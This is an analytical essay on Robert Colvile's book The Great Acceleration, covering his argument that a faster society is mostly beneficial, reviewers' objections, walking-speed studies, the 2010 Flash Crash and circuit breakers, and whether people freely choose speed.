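# Robert Colvile's The Great Acceleration (2016): its case for a faster society, its critics and its bearing on AI

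## The book, its author and its case that speed is mostly good

*The Great Acceleration: How the World Is Getting Faster, Faster* is a popular non-fiction book by the British journalist Robert Colvile. He uses "acceleration" to mean that things take less time and changes come closer together, across many areas of life at once. He thinks that digital technology is speeding up work, culture, news, politics, finance and private life, that people have largely chosen this, and that on balance it does them good. Earth scientists use "the Great Acceleration" for something different, the growth in human impact on the planet since about 1950.

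Bloomsbury published Colvile's *The Great Acceleration* in hardback in Britain in April 2016. The American edition followed in May, and Kirkus Reviews gives the date as 1 May. The British Library's catalogue lists nine chapters between an introduction and a conclusion, "Fast forward". The first two are "Permanent revolution" and "Quick reactions". The next five cover social life ("Fast friends"), culture ("The art of acceleration"), the media ("Tomorrow's news today"), politics ("The pace of politics") and finance ("Time is money"). The last two are "Planet express" and "Racing to destruction?". The references after the conclusion fill about 45 pages.

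In a short summary of *The Great Acceleration* on his website, Colvile writes that speed will improve everyone's life but also brings "extraordinary turbulence in its wake". He defends acceleration in the book and considers its costs real but mostly manageable.

### Colvile's career

Colvile spent the first decade of his working life at *The Daily Telegraph*. By his own account in *Who I Am*, he worked there as a news reporter, technology writer, science page editor, leader writer and columnist, and ended as the associate editor in charge of comment. He then became the first news director of BuzzFeed UK, where he oversaw coverage of the 2015 general election. He had therefore worked at both a newspaper and an online publisher before he wrote about the web's effect on news. He was freelancing when he published the book.

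Colvile's later career has been mostly in politics. In autumn 2016 he agreed to edit CapX, a website that argues for free markets, and in October 2017 he took over its parent, the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank that Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded in 1974. He wrote on his website, when announcing the move, that the country needed policies to cope with the changes he had described in the book. He took leave in 2019 to co-write the Conservative Party's election manifesto with Munira Mirza and Rachel Wolf, and in June 2020 he became a weekly political columnist for *The Sunday Times*.

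Colvile no longer runs the think tank. *Liam Halligan to run Thatcher's think tank* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) reported in July that he was stepping down as director. His successor, the economist Liam Halligan, wrote in September that Colvile was staying on part-time to work on small firms and entrepreneurship (*We have to get out of this high-debt, high-tax, low-growth doom loop*, 2026).

Colvile's politics have some bearing on the book, even though he took both think-tank jobs after it came out. According to the Civitas Institute's biography, *Robert Colvile*, he had already been a research fellow at the Centre for Policy Studies for many years alongside his journalism. A writer with that outlook will tend to treat what people buy and use as good evidence of what benefits them, and much of Colvile's case for speed relies on such evidence.

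### Earlier books on speed

Colvile promised readers of the hardback an online bibliography but produced it only when the British paperback appeared, explaining that life had got away from him, "ever so ironically". It lists books on subjects including the perception of time, dating, pop music, banking, farming and the environment. His short comments on the titles he found most useful show fairly precisely where he places himself.

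Colvile owes most to James Gleick's *Faster* (1999), an American science writer's survey of hurry in everyday life. He calls Gleick the father of the genre and says that he and others owe him "a tremendous debt". He notes that Gleick wrote before the internet had taken hold. That left room for a successor, since the smartphone, social media and most online trading and dating came later.

Colvile responds most directly to Carl Honoré's *In Praise of Slow* (2004). Honoré, a Canadian journalist, wrote in favour of the Slow movement, whose members try to take more time over food, work, medicine and much else. Colvile thinks Honoré's analysis is excellent but disagrees with "many" of his conclusions and recommendations. Both men describe people in a hurry and under strain, but they disagree about whether slowing down should be the general remedy.

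Colvile disagrees with Nicholas Carr about what the internet does to the mind. Carr's *The Shallows* (2010) argues that heavy internet use wears away the ability to sustain attention. Colvile's comment on it is affectionate and a little dismissive: "First and best of the 'technology is frying our minds' genre." He recommends Clive Thompson's *Smarter Than You Think* as the antidote. But he also takes a good deal from Carr. In an article for IBTimes UK, he borrows Carr's picture of the internet as a near-perfect trap for attention and adds that the mobile phone is the perfect way to deliver it.

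Colvile draws on two other entries in making his case. He calls the psychologist Robert Levine's *A Geography of Time*, on why people in some cultures move faster than others, "the definitive guide". He values Tom Standage's *The Victorian Internet*, a history of the telegraph, for the parallels it draws with the present. But the one book he wants everybody to read is Brigid Schulte's *Overwhelmed*, which is about stress.

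### The argument

The IBTimes UK article summarises the whole case, and Colvile (2017), in *The surprising upsides of an accelerating world*, applied it to office life for the website BBC Capital. He begins by claiming that hurry is social. He writes that people walking along a street keep to one beat, whatever their age, their height or the music in their headphones. On this view, each place has a tempo, which researchers call its pace of life and measure by how fast people do everyday things. Colvile adds that the tempo is rising. He cites a survey of about thirty cities in the early 1990s and a British Council repeat some fifteen years later that found a quicker pace. He also says that people talk faster, take up social trends sooner and have less patience with queues.

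Society is speeding up for several reasons, of which technology is only the most visible. The publisher's blurb for Colvile's book lists Silicon Valley's "cult of disruption", the advance of technology and a basic human appetite for novelty and convenience. The host of a radio-style interview with Colvile, *How the World is Getting Faster, Faster* (2016), added the move to cities, employers' demands for productivity and global competition. People meet more often in cities, so ideas, fashions and deals pass between them sooner. Competition makes firms match each other's speed, because once one firm delivers in a day, its rivals can hardly go on taking a week.

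In *It's official*, a column for the *Independent* about the forthcoming book, Millard (2016) gave everyday examples of acceleration. Passengers tap a card to board a bus instead of hunting for change, a fashion disappears from the shops once one delivery has sold out, and a film that opens on a Friday may close a week later. Her own report on a festival in 1991, written on a typewriter and sent by fax, appeared in print four days after the event, whereas in 2016 she read a review of a musical within an hour of the cast leaving the stage.

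Colvile draws on psychology to explain the appetite for novelty. A new email, or just knowing that one has arrived, sets off a small burst of excitement in the brain. He cites a 2003 experiment in which researchers asked 220 students to go without their mobile phones for 72 hours, and only three managed it. In another, researchers left people alone with their thoughts for fifteen minutes. Most disliked it, and in a follow-up many chose to give themselves a painful electric shock to relieve the boredom. These results are good evidence that people hate being cut off or unoccupied, but weaker evidence that they want a faster life, because people can crave stimulation and still regret the craving. Colvile himself calls the hold that phones have on people "dependence".

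Colvile's central argument, which he makes in IBTimes UK, is that the forces of acceleration are so powerful "because they're what we've actually chosen". People like to learn new things, get fresh information and be entertained, and faster technology gives them more of all three. He goes further in the BBC article, saying that whenever people can choose between fast and slow they choose fast, while reserving the right to complain about it, and that most would refuse to give the technology back. He also says people complain about being busy almost as a boast, because being rushed means being important and in demand.

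Economists call this sort of inference revealed preference. It gives more weight to what people do than to what they say, which lets Colvile accept that complaints about speed are everywhere without accepting that speed has made people worse off. His case depends on this step, because if people had speed forced on them, he could show at most that it cannot be stopped. The publisher's description of *The Great Acceleration* blurs the difference between speed that cannot be stopped and speed that people choose when it says that people are unlikely to be able to slow down "or even want to". Critics have good reason to ask how free the choice can be when everyone on the street is moving at the same pace.

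Colvile's second reason for discounting the complaints is that people made similar ones about earlier inventions. Critics of the telegraph objected that people were using it for frivolous gossip rather than commercial and military news. Others warned that the railway would let criminals move from town to town. Opponents of the bicycle said it would encourage unmarried couples to take amorous trips to the countryside, and that women who rode too much would develop "bicycle face", with bulging eyes and harsh wrinkles. Critics of magazines feared that families would stop talking round the fire in the evening and each read a private publication instead. The public took up all four inventions anyway, and Colvile sums up the result as "moral panic but material progress".

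The pattern he points to is certainly old. The Spectator Australia's review of the book, *Fast and furious* (2016), opens with familiar complaints about hurried meals, skim-reading and the death of conversation, all from the late nineteenth century. But Colvile's examples prove less than they seem to. "Bicycle face" was nonsense, but people surely did gossip by telegraph and read magazines in silence. Critics of those habits had the facts roughly right and were wrong, if at all, about how much they mattered. Colvile also picks alarms that now look quaint. A fair test would include warnings about new technology that proved justified, and his article has none.

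He then argues that speed is good for people. According to the IBTimes UK article, a faster life goes with better health, more innovation and livelier, more prosperous communities. In the BBC piece he cites research linking a quick pace to higher productivity and greater wellbeing. He describes the relationship as "correlated", so the research leaves open whether speed makes places rich or the other way round. The link still supports a more modest claim, that people who choose speed are not choosing something bad for them, as smokers do. If they were, one would expect the fastest places to be visibly worse off, and he says that they are not.

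Colvile therefore argues that people should learn when to go fast and when to go slow, rather than slow everything down. He expects life to divide increasingly between the hectic and the considered, and thinks that people who manage the division well can have the benefits of both. In *Life is speeding up*, a column first published by the *Guardian*, he wrote that both society and individuals must find ways of "harnessing and channelling acceleration, rather than letting it overpower us".

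### The costs he concedes and the remedies he offers

Colvile acknowledges that a faster society also does harm. He told IBTimes UK readers that more and more people suffer from stress, that depression and mental illness are rising among the young, and that people get less proper sleep and recover less as a result. He sees the strain most clearly among professionals, who try to be perfect employees and perfect parents at once and never fully stop working, because there may always be something in the inbox.

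Distraction is the harm Colvile documents most fully. Each switch of attention, even a glance at an email alert, is mentally draining, and he cites a 2005 study in which the average worker spent only eleven minutes on a task before an interruption. He also quotes research by Jonathan Spira, head of the advisory firm Basex, in which 94% of workers had at some point felt too overwhelmed by information to function. He answers concerns about stress partly with a distinction psychologists draw between distress, which is harmful, and "eustress", the pleasant tension of taking on a hard task and mastering it. He thinks people who worry about pressure at work forget the second kind. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the extra pressure is eustress.

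According to Kirkus Reviews, Colvile thinks the digital generation is fragile and narcissistic, but also less materialistic than its parents, more socially liberal and at ease with the modern world.

His remedies are personal and, he admits, not rocket science. He suggests muting email notifications, putting screens away before bed or filtering their light, getting enough sleep, and taking exercise, yoga or massage. He also advises fifteen minutes of quiet breathing a day and doing one task at a time. His boldest claim is that even a small amount of mindfulness training can "more than repair the damage" that screens do to concentration, but he cites no study in the article to support it.

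Most of this advice is limited if tempo is shared, which is Colvile's own starting point. A worker who mutes her email still has colleagues who expect an answer within the hour. The more promising items on his list are the ones that a group adopts together, because they can change what other people expect. He recommends that families ban phones from the kitchen table, and he mentions a small study in which workers became less stressed and more focused when researchers barred them from checking their inboxes.

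## How the argument runs in work, culture, news, politics and finance

In each main chapter of *The Great Acceleration*, Colvile first sets out the alarming effects of speed on one part of life, then explains why the benefits outweigh them, according to a review by the popular science writer Brian Clegg. Clegg liked the book but thought many of the reassurances were weaker than the worries they were meant to answer.

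### Work

Colvile blames the hurry of office life on the volume of information workers receive. He takes from the 2005 study a figure of one interruption every eleven minutes, which comes to more than forty in an eight-hour day. In his BBC Capital article, he also reports that two thirds of workers in Jonathan Spira's research felt they lacked the time to get everything done, and that people who spend longer at the office have a higher risk of stroke. He cites an online survey of 7,331 American workers in which more than half had not taken all their holiday, most often because they worried about how much work would be waiting when they returned. That finding is awkward for his view that people choose speed, since these workers gave up time off out of worry.

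Colvile writes that acceleration has "cut out the slack" across society. Slack is spare time or capacity that lets a person, firm or system absorb errors and shocks. His example is the leisurely two-hour lunch. Even spare time that sounds like pure waste can help keep delays short. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait before a worker starts a job is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of the day the worker is busy. If the worker is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the average job length. At 95%, it is nineteen times. Filling the last gaps in the day gets somewhat more work done but makes delays far longer, and one task that overruns holds up everything behind it.

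Colvile sets eustress, the pleasant kind of strain, against these harms. His evidence is that most people say they like their jobs. In one survey, almost eight in ten British workers said they were somewhat, mostly or completely happy at work, compared with 74% across Europe and 88% in the United States. Another British survey, by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, found 64% satisfied and 16% dissatisfied, a slight improvement on the year before. These figures make general misery at work hard to believe, but they are weak evidence about pace. People can like a job for its pay or their colleagues and still dislike the rush, and a survey of people in work misses anyone who left because of it.

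He also argues that machines have taken over many dull and dangerous tasks. Cranes unload cargo that stevedores once carried, computers scan tax returns that clerks once read, and only 1% to 4% of workers in the European Union now have jobs that count as arduous or hazardous. Software has cut the time needed to produce one kind of legal document for a bank from about three hours to three minutes. The safety gains are real, but they come from mechanisation, and a crane would make a dock safer even if the pace of life stayed the same.

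The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews agreed with Colvile that multitasking is "a fraud" and complained only that readers had heard most of his account of distraction before.

### Culture

Colvile grants that the internet is full of shallow lists and cat videos, and he counts the shortening of shots in Hollywood films among the signs of a faster life. He answers, according to Steven Poole's Spectator review *Fast and furious*, that 700-page novels and box sets of sophisticated television drama are still blockbusters. People who skim all day will also spend a weekend on a single story. Colvile expects life in general to divide this way between the hectic and the considered, and culture is probably where he can show it most easily.

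The harm Colvile takes most seriously is what Clegg calls the squeezed middle. Publishing used to support "midlist" authors, who never wrote a bestseller but sold enough to live on. Clegg says that authors now either write bestsellers or earn very little, and he is convinced by Colvile's argument that other fields are going the same way.

One cause is that anyone can now publish a book or a song at almost no cost, so the number of works grows much faster than the time people have for them. If a million readers each buy ten books a year, the average title sells 1,000 copies when there are 10,000 titles to choose from, but only 100 when there are 100,000.

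Network effects then concentrate sales in the biggest sellers. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a social network does. Entertainment works similarly because people want to watch what their friends are discussing, and shops and websites give the most space to whatever is already selling. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and it grows faster when a new series reaches every viewer on the same day. Books that once sold moderately well lose some readers to the hits and others to the mass of new titles.

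In the 2000s many people expected the internet to help small producers. An online shop has unlimited shelf space, so it can stock the "long tail" of niche works that each sell a few copies, and their combined sales might rival those of the hits. Colvile replies, in Clegg's summary, that the tail has turned out much longer and thinner than its proponents predicted. Shops and platforms can still profit from it because they collect a little on every sale, but few authors in the tail can live on their share.

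Colvile's good news that long novels can still succeed does not answer this worry, which is about how many people can make a living from writing. A 700-page novel can be a hit if it sells a million copies, but the market no longer supports one that sells 4,000. Clegg makes a related objection about jobs. By Colvile's own account, the process destroys many good mid-range jobs and leaves a few very well-paid jobs and a large number of menial ones, and Clegg finds it hard to share his enthusiasm for that.

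Network effects may also slow acceleration. Poole notes that Colvile himself says companies such as Facebook gained monopoly power very quickly, and that this power might keep later challengers from disrupting them. Facebook's unofficial motto had by then changed from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure).

### News

Colvile discussed journalism in a talk at the London School of Economics on 15 November 2016, a week after Donald Trump won the American presidency. According to an account by Jill Russo, a master's student there, he said people seem to feel the way they get information is "kind of broken". He attributed this to acceleration in three areas: how fast news travels, how much each journalist has to do, and how quickly the old business models are failing.

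These pressures reinforce one another. News websites earn too little, so publishers cut staff, and the remaining reporters have more to write and less time to check it. They may rush to cover a story that is already drawing traffic before anyone has verified the main facts. Their versions draw still more traffic, which makes the story look more important than it is. False reports spread the same way true ones do. Russo describes a news market much like the one for books, with only attention-grabbing items and very good ones circulating widely on social media and nobody wanting to pay for either.

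Colvile puts his hope in better selection of stories. Readers now come to stories one at a time instead of buying a whole newspaper, so the traditional editor may become obsolete. But somebody must still sort the good from the bad, and he called that work a "growth market". Merit can win if journalists produce very good work and readers choose to promote it. "We don't have to race to destruction if we don't want to," he concluded. Russo asked in reply what happens if people do want to. The question is a fair one for Colvile in particular, because his general argument treats what people choose as a guide to what is good for them, and people's choices also create the traffic that rewards unchecked stories.

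The book's defence of BuzzFeed, Colvile's former employer, annoyed Clegg most. By Clegg's account, Colvile describes the decline of traditional reporting, then offers BuzzFeed as an example of how things have improved, saying that people who mock its viral posts have not seen the craft behind them. Clegg answers that well-crafted posts are not necessarily worthwhile and may be "beautifully polished crap". He says BBC News gets things wrong but tries to be balanced, and he sees no such effort in Colvile's examples of the future. Colvile is also keen on citizen journalism. Clegg thinks Colvile says too little about how the platforms that carry it control the agenda, and too easily dismisses readers' tendency to see only views they already hold.

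Clegg is right about craft, but he may have underrated BuzzFeed's reporters. They won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021 for an investigation of detention camps in Xinjiang, China. Two years later the company closed its news division because it could not make it profitable. The failing business model that Colvile described at the LSE was a bigger problem for BuzzFeed's journalism than its quality.

### Politics

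Round-the-clock news also changes how politicians spend their time. A minister who ignores a story in the morning may find by lunchtime that opponents have settled what it means, so commenting on everything is safer. According to Poole's summary, Colvile concedes that this encourages politicians to waste time on gossip and soundbites.

Government can be absurdly slow. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Colvile told of a British minister in charge of two departments who had to write himself a formal letter requesting a change of policy, then wrote back to refuse the request.

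Colvile thinks speed could improve politics in two ways. Online petitions may strengthen democracy, since people can raise an issue without waiting for an election or for a party to take it up. Governments can also save a lot of money by having small in-house teams of developers write their software. Under a traditional contract, officials specify a whole system in advance and a supplier delivers it years later, when mistakes are expensive to correct. A small "agile" team releases a simple version early, watches people use it and fixes problems within weeks.

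The case for in-house teams is strong, because their speed comes from finding errors sooner. But neither proposal deals with the harm Colvile began with. Better software does not free a minister from the news cycle, and a successful petition gives ministers one more thing to respond to immediately. This may be part of why Clegg found the politics chapter's positive ending so unconvincing. He was writing before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, and he compared the two decisions because the benefits and risks of both were so uncertain that he found it hard to take a side.

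Poole reports that Colvile wants regulation in politics and finance "rather than slamming on the brakes". It is hard to see what a regulator could do about a politician's urge to comment, but the idea is much clearer in finance, where regulators have tried it.

### Finance

In 2000 people still made most American share trades on an exchange floor or over the telephone, but ten years later computers handled nearly all of them. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, gave the Senate the figures as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The fastest trading venues could accept, carry out and reply to an order in less than a thousandth of a second. High-frequency trading, in which computer programs buy and sell securities in fractions of a second, made up more than half of share trading volume, and a single firm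 could make over a million trades in a day.

Trading firms compete on speed because the first to react takes the profit. If a trader offers a share at $100.00 and news makes it worth $100.25, a faster firm can buy at the old price before the trader can withdraw the offer. The next-fastest firm gets nothing, so even a tiny speed advantage is worth paying for. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in an American futures market on three ordinary days in May 2010. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty.

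Other investors gain something from this race. Many large funds told the SEC that their trading costs had fallen, because competition between electronic traders had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and brokers' commissions had never been lower. But the race also creates a danger that an error will spread before anyone can stop it. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

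The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated the crash together, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote their report at length. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already jumpy and buyers scarce, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

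The fund used a program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule was dangerous because a panic could make the program sell faster. If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in a minute, the target for the next minute would be 1,800. If alarm doubled the volume, the target would rise to 3,600, even though much of the extra trading came from people trying to get out of the market. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes.

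High-frequency traders and other short-term dealers bought some of these contracts at first, as did traders who profit from price gaps between markets. This last group bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, or funds that held them, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

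The main share indices fell by more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost all of that loss within a few more minutes. Two of the ten largest companies on the market temporarily lost 36.7% and 19.5% of their value, and 326 securities fell by more than 60%. Some sold for a penny or less because dealers had left "stub quotes" in the system, which were offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

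A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, and much longer to decide whether it makes sense. In that quarter-second, systems that respond in a thousandth of a second can go through 250 rounds of trading, each starting from the prices the last one produced. One program's sale lowers a price, which prompts another program to sell a related share. That sale triggers a customer's standing order to sell if the price drops. Prices can fall this way without anyone believing that the companies are worth less.

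High-frequency traders were less to blame for the crash than their reputation suggests. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account that traded the E-mini, found that these firms traded the same way during the crash as on the three days before. But all the short-term dealers together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Dealers keep their holdings low because it is expensive to stand ready for a rare flood of selling, so the market had little spare capacity when the sale came. Crashes can also happen without such fast trading. Schapiro pointed out that the fall of October 1987 was steeper and lasted longer, although trading was slower then and relied less on technology.

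A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the E-mini. The exchange's software halts trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half of one per cent. During the pause traders could place, change or cancel orders, but none were filled. Trading then restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. The pause broke the chain because, without trades, there were no new prices for programs to react to. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing in the official report supports it, since prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb.

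Regulators then introduced similar pauses, known as circuit breakers, for individual shares. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* dates the first rules to 10 June 2010 and their extension to more securities to 10 September. Trading in a share stopped if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes and made brokers check orders for risk before sending them to an exchange. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the present system, which combines market-wide halts with limits on how far each share's price can move. Those limits double for most large shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

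This record supports Colvile's preference for regulation over stopping the technology. Regulators left trading as fast as before and added slack when it was most likely to matter. Colvile also has some sympathy for delay, and in his reading list he calls *Wait*, the business writer Frank Partnoy's book on the power of patience, "fascinating". But the rules for individual shares came only after the damage, and exchanges and regulators had to impose them on everyone because any firm that paused alone would have lost trades to its rivals. Clegg thinks it should frighten people that the financial system is "pretty much out of human control". Nobody was steering the market during those thirteen minutes, but people had designed the pause that ended the fall in the E-mini. In markets this fast, most human control has to consist of rules written before the trouble starts.

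### Food, transport and the environment

Clegg reads Colvile as claiming that people no longer care much about eating and would rather have anything quick, and calls this a "bizarre generalisation". Colvile also writes that Uber will bring people the taxi of their choice, "particularly in cities". Clegg replies that in 2016 it did so only in cities. He complains that Colvile sometimes mistakes life in London for life everywhere, which matters in a book about how a whole society lives.

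The environment is a harder problem for Colvile, because the people who enjoy a faster life and those who suffer its effects on the climate may live generations apart. Kirkus Reviews describes him as hoping that technology will accelerate enough to solve climate change, and calls this part of the book "a little fuzzy". The criticism is fair, because the hope depends on how soon the technology arrives. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the air for centuries, so a late invention would have to undo old damage as well as prevent more. Colvile can point to solar power, which has become about 90% cheaper since 2010, but global emissions still rose over that period as demand for energy grew faster than clean sources could meet it.

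## Three objections: whether life is speeding up, whether people choose it and whether it does them good

Reviewers mostly enjoyed *The Great Acceleration*, though several doubted its argument. *The Times* and Colvile's old employer, *The Daily Telegraph*, published favourable reviews. In the *Independent*, Millard agreed with Colvile that speed is good for people, and mentioned that she could now do a week's food shopping for a family of six in twelve minutes. Poole called the book "excellently researched and thoughtful". But the Kirkus reviewer found little that James Gleick had not said in *Faster* seventeen years earlier, and valued the book mainly as a record of how habits had changed since. Clegg gave it four stars out of five. He accepted Colvile's reassurances about social media and the young but doubted the book's other reassurances. His doubts carry some weight because people sometimes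 criticise his own books for being too positive about technology.

### Is life speeding up?

Poole suspected that Colvile had mistaken one unusual decade for a trend. The iPhone, Facebook, Twitter and Uber had all appeared in the years just before the book, and nothing guaranteed that the next decade would bring as much change. Poole also gave suburban trains as a reason to doubt that everything was getting faster.

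Danny Dorling, a geographer at Oxford, goes much further in *Slowdown* (2020). He drew about a thousand diagrams of how quickly various things are changing. In Stir to Action's *Slowing Down*, he writes that he found only four things still speeding up: flights, the number of university graduates, carbon pollution and the temperature of the planet. Theo Curtis, a government economist who reviewed *Slowdown* for the London School of Economics, contrasts it with Colvile's book and summarises its evidence. Women had 5.4 children on average in the 1960s and 2.5 in the 2010s. Growth in world output peaked in 1954. The inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electrification and the internal combustion engine, changed life more than digital ones have. Dorling also argues, in WGBH's *The Slow Burn of a Long Term Slowdown* (2020), that people's lives today differ less from their parents' lives than their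 parents' lives did from their grandparents'.

Much of this is compatible with Colvile's account, because the two men measure different things. For Dorling, a population that grows by 80 million one year and 70 million the next is slowing down, although it is still growing. Colvile is interested in how long things take, and a parcel can arrive in a day instead of a week even in a country whose population and economy have stopped growing. Dorling's diagrams count against Colvile's subtitle, *How the World Is Getting Faster, Faster*, if it means that change itself keeps gaining speed. They disagree outright about technology. Dorling doubted that human-level AI was close, and that part of his case has aged badly.

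Dorling's critics mostly accept his data but reject the calm future he predicts from them. Curtis points out that incomes became much more equal during the century of fast growth, so there is little reason to expect slow growth to make them more equal still. Gareth Dale, a political economist at Brunel University London, agrees that the long surge in human activity is losing momentum but expects instability to follow. Dorling predicted fewer epidemics in a book that was being printed when Covid-19 appeared. He also reasoned that the climate would keep changing steadily because it had done so all his life. Dale calls this "staggeringly blasé" because warming can push ice sheets or forests past a point where the damage causes further damage.

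Researchers have mostly measured the pace of everyday life with stopwatches. *The Pace of Life in 31 Countries* (Levine and Norenzayan, 1999) reports the survey that Colvile cites. Between 1992 and 1995, the researchers' helpers timed people walking alone for 60 feet along flat, uncrowded pavements in city centres during business hours, usually 35 men and 35 women. They also timed postal clerks selling a stamp and checked the accuracy of fifteen bank clocks in each country. Levine and Norenzayan combined the three measures into an index, in which Switzerland was fastest, the United States sixteenth and Mexico last.

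The psychologist Richard Wiseman and the British Council repeated the walking test in 2006. Their researchers secretly timed thousands of pedestrians in 32 cities, according to *International experiment finds pace of life is speeding up by 10 percent* (Yemen Times, 2007). Walking speed had risen by about 10% on average, and Marketplace's *Speeding up on the world's sidewalks* (2007) reported that the sharpest increases were in China and Singapore. The change was uneven across seven cities included in both surveys.

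| City | Seconds to walk 60 feet, 1992–95 | Seconds, 2006 | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 14.75 | 10.55 | +40% |
| Guangzhou | 14.26 | 10.94 | +30% |
| Dublin | 11.13 | 11.03 | +1% |
| New York | 12.03 | 12.00 | 0% |
| London | 12.00 | 12.17 | −1% |
| Paris | 12.34 | 12.65 | −2% |
| Tokyo | 12.11 | 12.83 | −6% |

People in New York, London, Paris and Tokyo took up the web and the mobile phone between these two surveys, but walked no faster in the second. The numbers are rough, because each comes from a few dozen walkers and the two teams may have chosen different streets. Tokyo's fall could therefore be chance, and Singapore's increase looks suspiciously large. Still, an average increase of 10% is poor evidence that life sped up in the cities Colvile mostly writes about.

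Levine also had figures from 1980 for a few cities. Londoners took 12.03 seconds then, almost exactly the same as in the 1990s and in 2006. New Yorkers got faster, from 13.65 seconds in 1980 to 12.03 in the 1990s, but over the same years the city's postal clerks slowed from 28 seconds to 37 and its bank clocks became less accurate. Romans sped up on all three measures.

The most careful comparison over time is *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* (Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which used software to track each pedestrian in film of two places in New York, one in Boston and one in Philadelphia. The urbanist William Whyte and his students shot the earlier film in 1979 and 1980, and the later film dates from 2008 to 2010. The average speed of people on the move rose 13%, from 1.25 to 1.41 metres per second. The median rose slightly more than 15%, which is closer to the figure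 the researchers and the press gave. The share of people lingering fell from 43% to 26%, and in Boston's Downtown Crossing from 54% to 14%. In 1980 about one person in twenty joined somebody after arriving, but by 2010 only one in fifty did. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Exploring the social life of urban spaces through AI*.

The old and new films were not always shot under the same conditions. The Bryant Park films date from April 1980 and December 2008, and people walk faster in the cold. On Chestnut Street in Philadelphia, the old film starts at 10:30 in the morning and the new one at about 8:30, when more people are hurrying to work. But walking speed rose at all four places, including the steps of the Metropolitan Museum, where both films date from summer, so some of the increase is probably real.

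Digital technology can explain only part of the change, because most of those thirty years passed before smartphones were common. Fewer than 40% of American adults had one in 2010, according to BBC Science Focus' *We're walking much faster than 40 years ago*, and fewer than 10% of the people in the films were using a phone of any kind. Using a phone also slows people down. Barkley and Lepp (2016) timed pedestrians over 50 metres and found that they took 35.3 seconds without a phone, 37.9 while texting and 39.3 while talking. Phones may still have an indirect effect. Carlo Ratti, who worked on the film study, suggests in MIT News' *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find* that people now text before they meet, so they have less reason to linger in the street. His team also mentions coffee shops, which moved some of the lingering indoors.

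The stopwatch figures suggest an earlier cause, at least in New York, where nearly all the increase in walking speed came before the early 1990s. Salazar-Miranda and colleagues think higher wages may be responsible, since a wasted minute is worth more to a well-paid person. Their own sites fit this idea only loosely, because Chestnut Street had the fastest walkers in both periods even though jobs around it paid less than those near Bryant Park or Downtown Crossing.

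Better evidence for Colvile comes from the workplace. Magowan reports in *Putting Time at the Heart of Political Ecology* that a third of British workers say they work at very high speed all or almost all of the time, up from 17% in 1992. Although these are workers' own judgements, and people may have become more willing to call their work fast, a near doubling is hard to attribute to wording or mood.

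### Do people choose it?

Magowan cites that figure against Colvile in a 2020 essay for the *Green European Journal*. He finds it odd that Colvile tells people to develop strategies to cope with something they supposedly bring on themselves. That isn't quite a contradiction, since people choose to have children and then have to cope with them. Magowan has a better point when he says that people find it hard to work and spend less than everyone around them. Their choices depend on what others are already doing.

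Suppose two colleagues can each answer email in the evening or switch off. If both switch off, each gets a free evening worth 3. If only one answers, that person impresses the boss and gets 4, while the other looks idle and gets 1. If both answer, neither stands out and each gets 2. Each does better by answering, whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. So both answer and get 2, when they could have had 3. The fact that they freely choose the faster option every night doesn't show that they like the result.

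Colvile's argument that people choose speed is much stronger where one person's speed puts no pressure on anyone else. Millard's twelve-minute food shop doesn't make her neighbours hurry, and if she keeps shopping that way she presumably prefers it. The argument is weakest for office hours, email and careers, where people compete, and these also produce most of the stress that Colvile concedes exists.

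Offering people different terms can help show whether they prefer a fast-paced life or are trapped in it. Some Austrian collective agreements let workers take extra time off instead of a pay rise, and Magowan admits that few do. Colvile could fairly count this in his favour. Magowan blames a cycle of working and spending, in which people measure their income against their neighbours' and so find it hard to give any up. Low take-up fits both explanations, because each worker still decides alone. A better test would be a vote on a rule for everybody, such as the "right to disconnect" from work messages outside hours that France, Spain and Italy have given workers. If people who answer email at midnight would vote to stop everyone from doing so, then their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want.

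The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the fullest theory of how people end up hurried without anyone intending it. In *Social Acceleration* (2013) he separates three processes. Technology gets faster, so a message or a journey takes less time. Social change gets faster, so jobs, habits and knowledge go out of date sooner. The pace of life also rises, by which Rosa means that people fit more actions and experiences into each hour. Colvile's "acceleration" covers all three. Rosa asks why people feel so short of time when faster technology saves it and ought to make life calmer. Monocle's *Why are we walking so quickly?* reports his observation that people felt busier even though statistics showed they had more free time.

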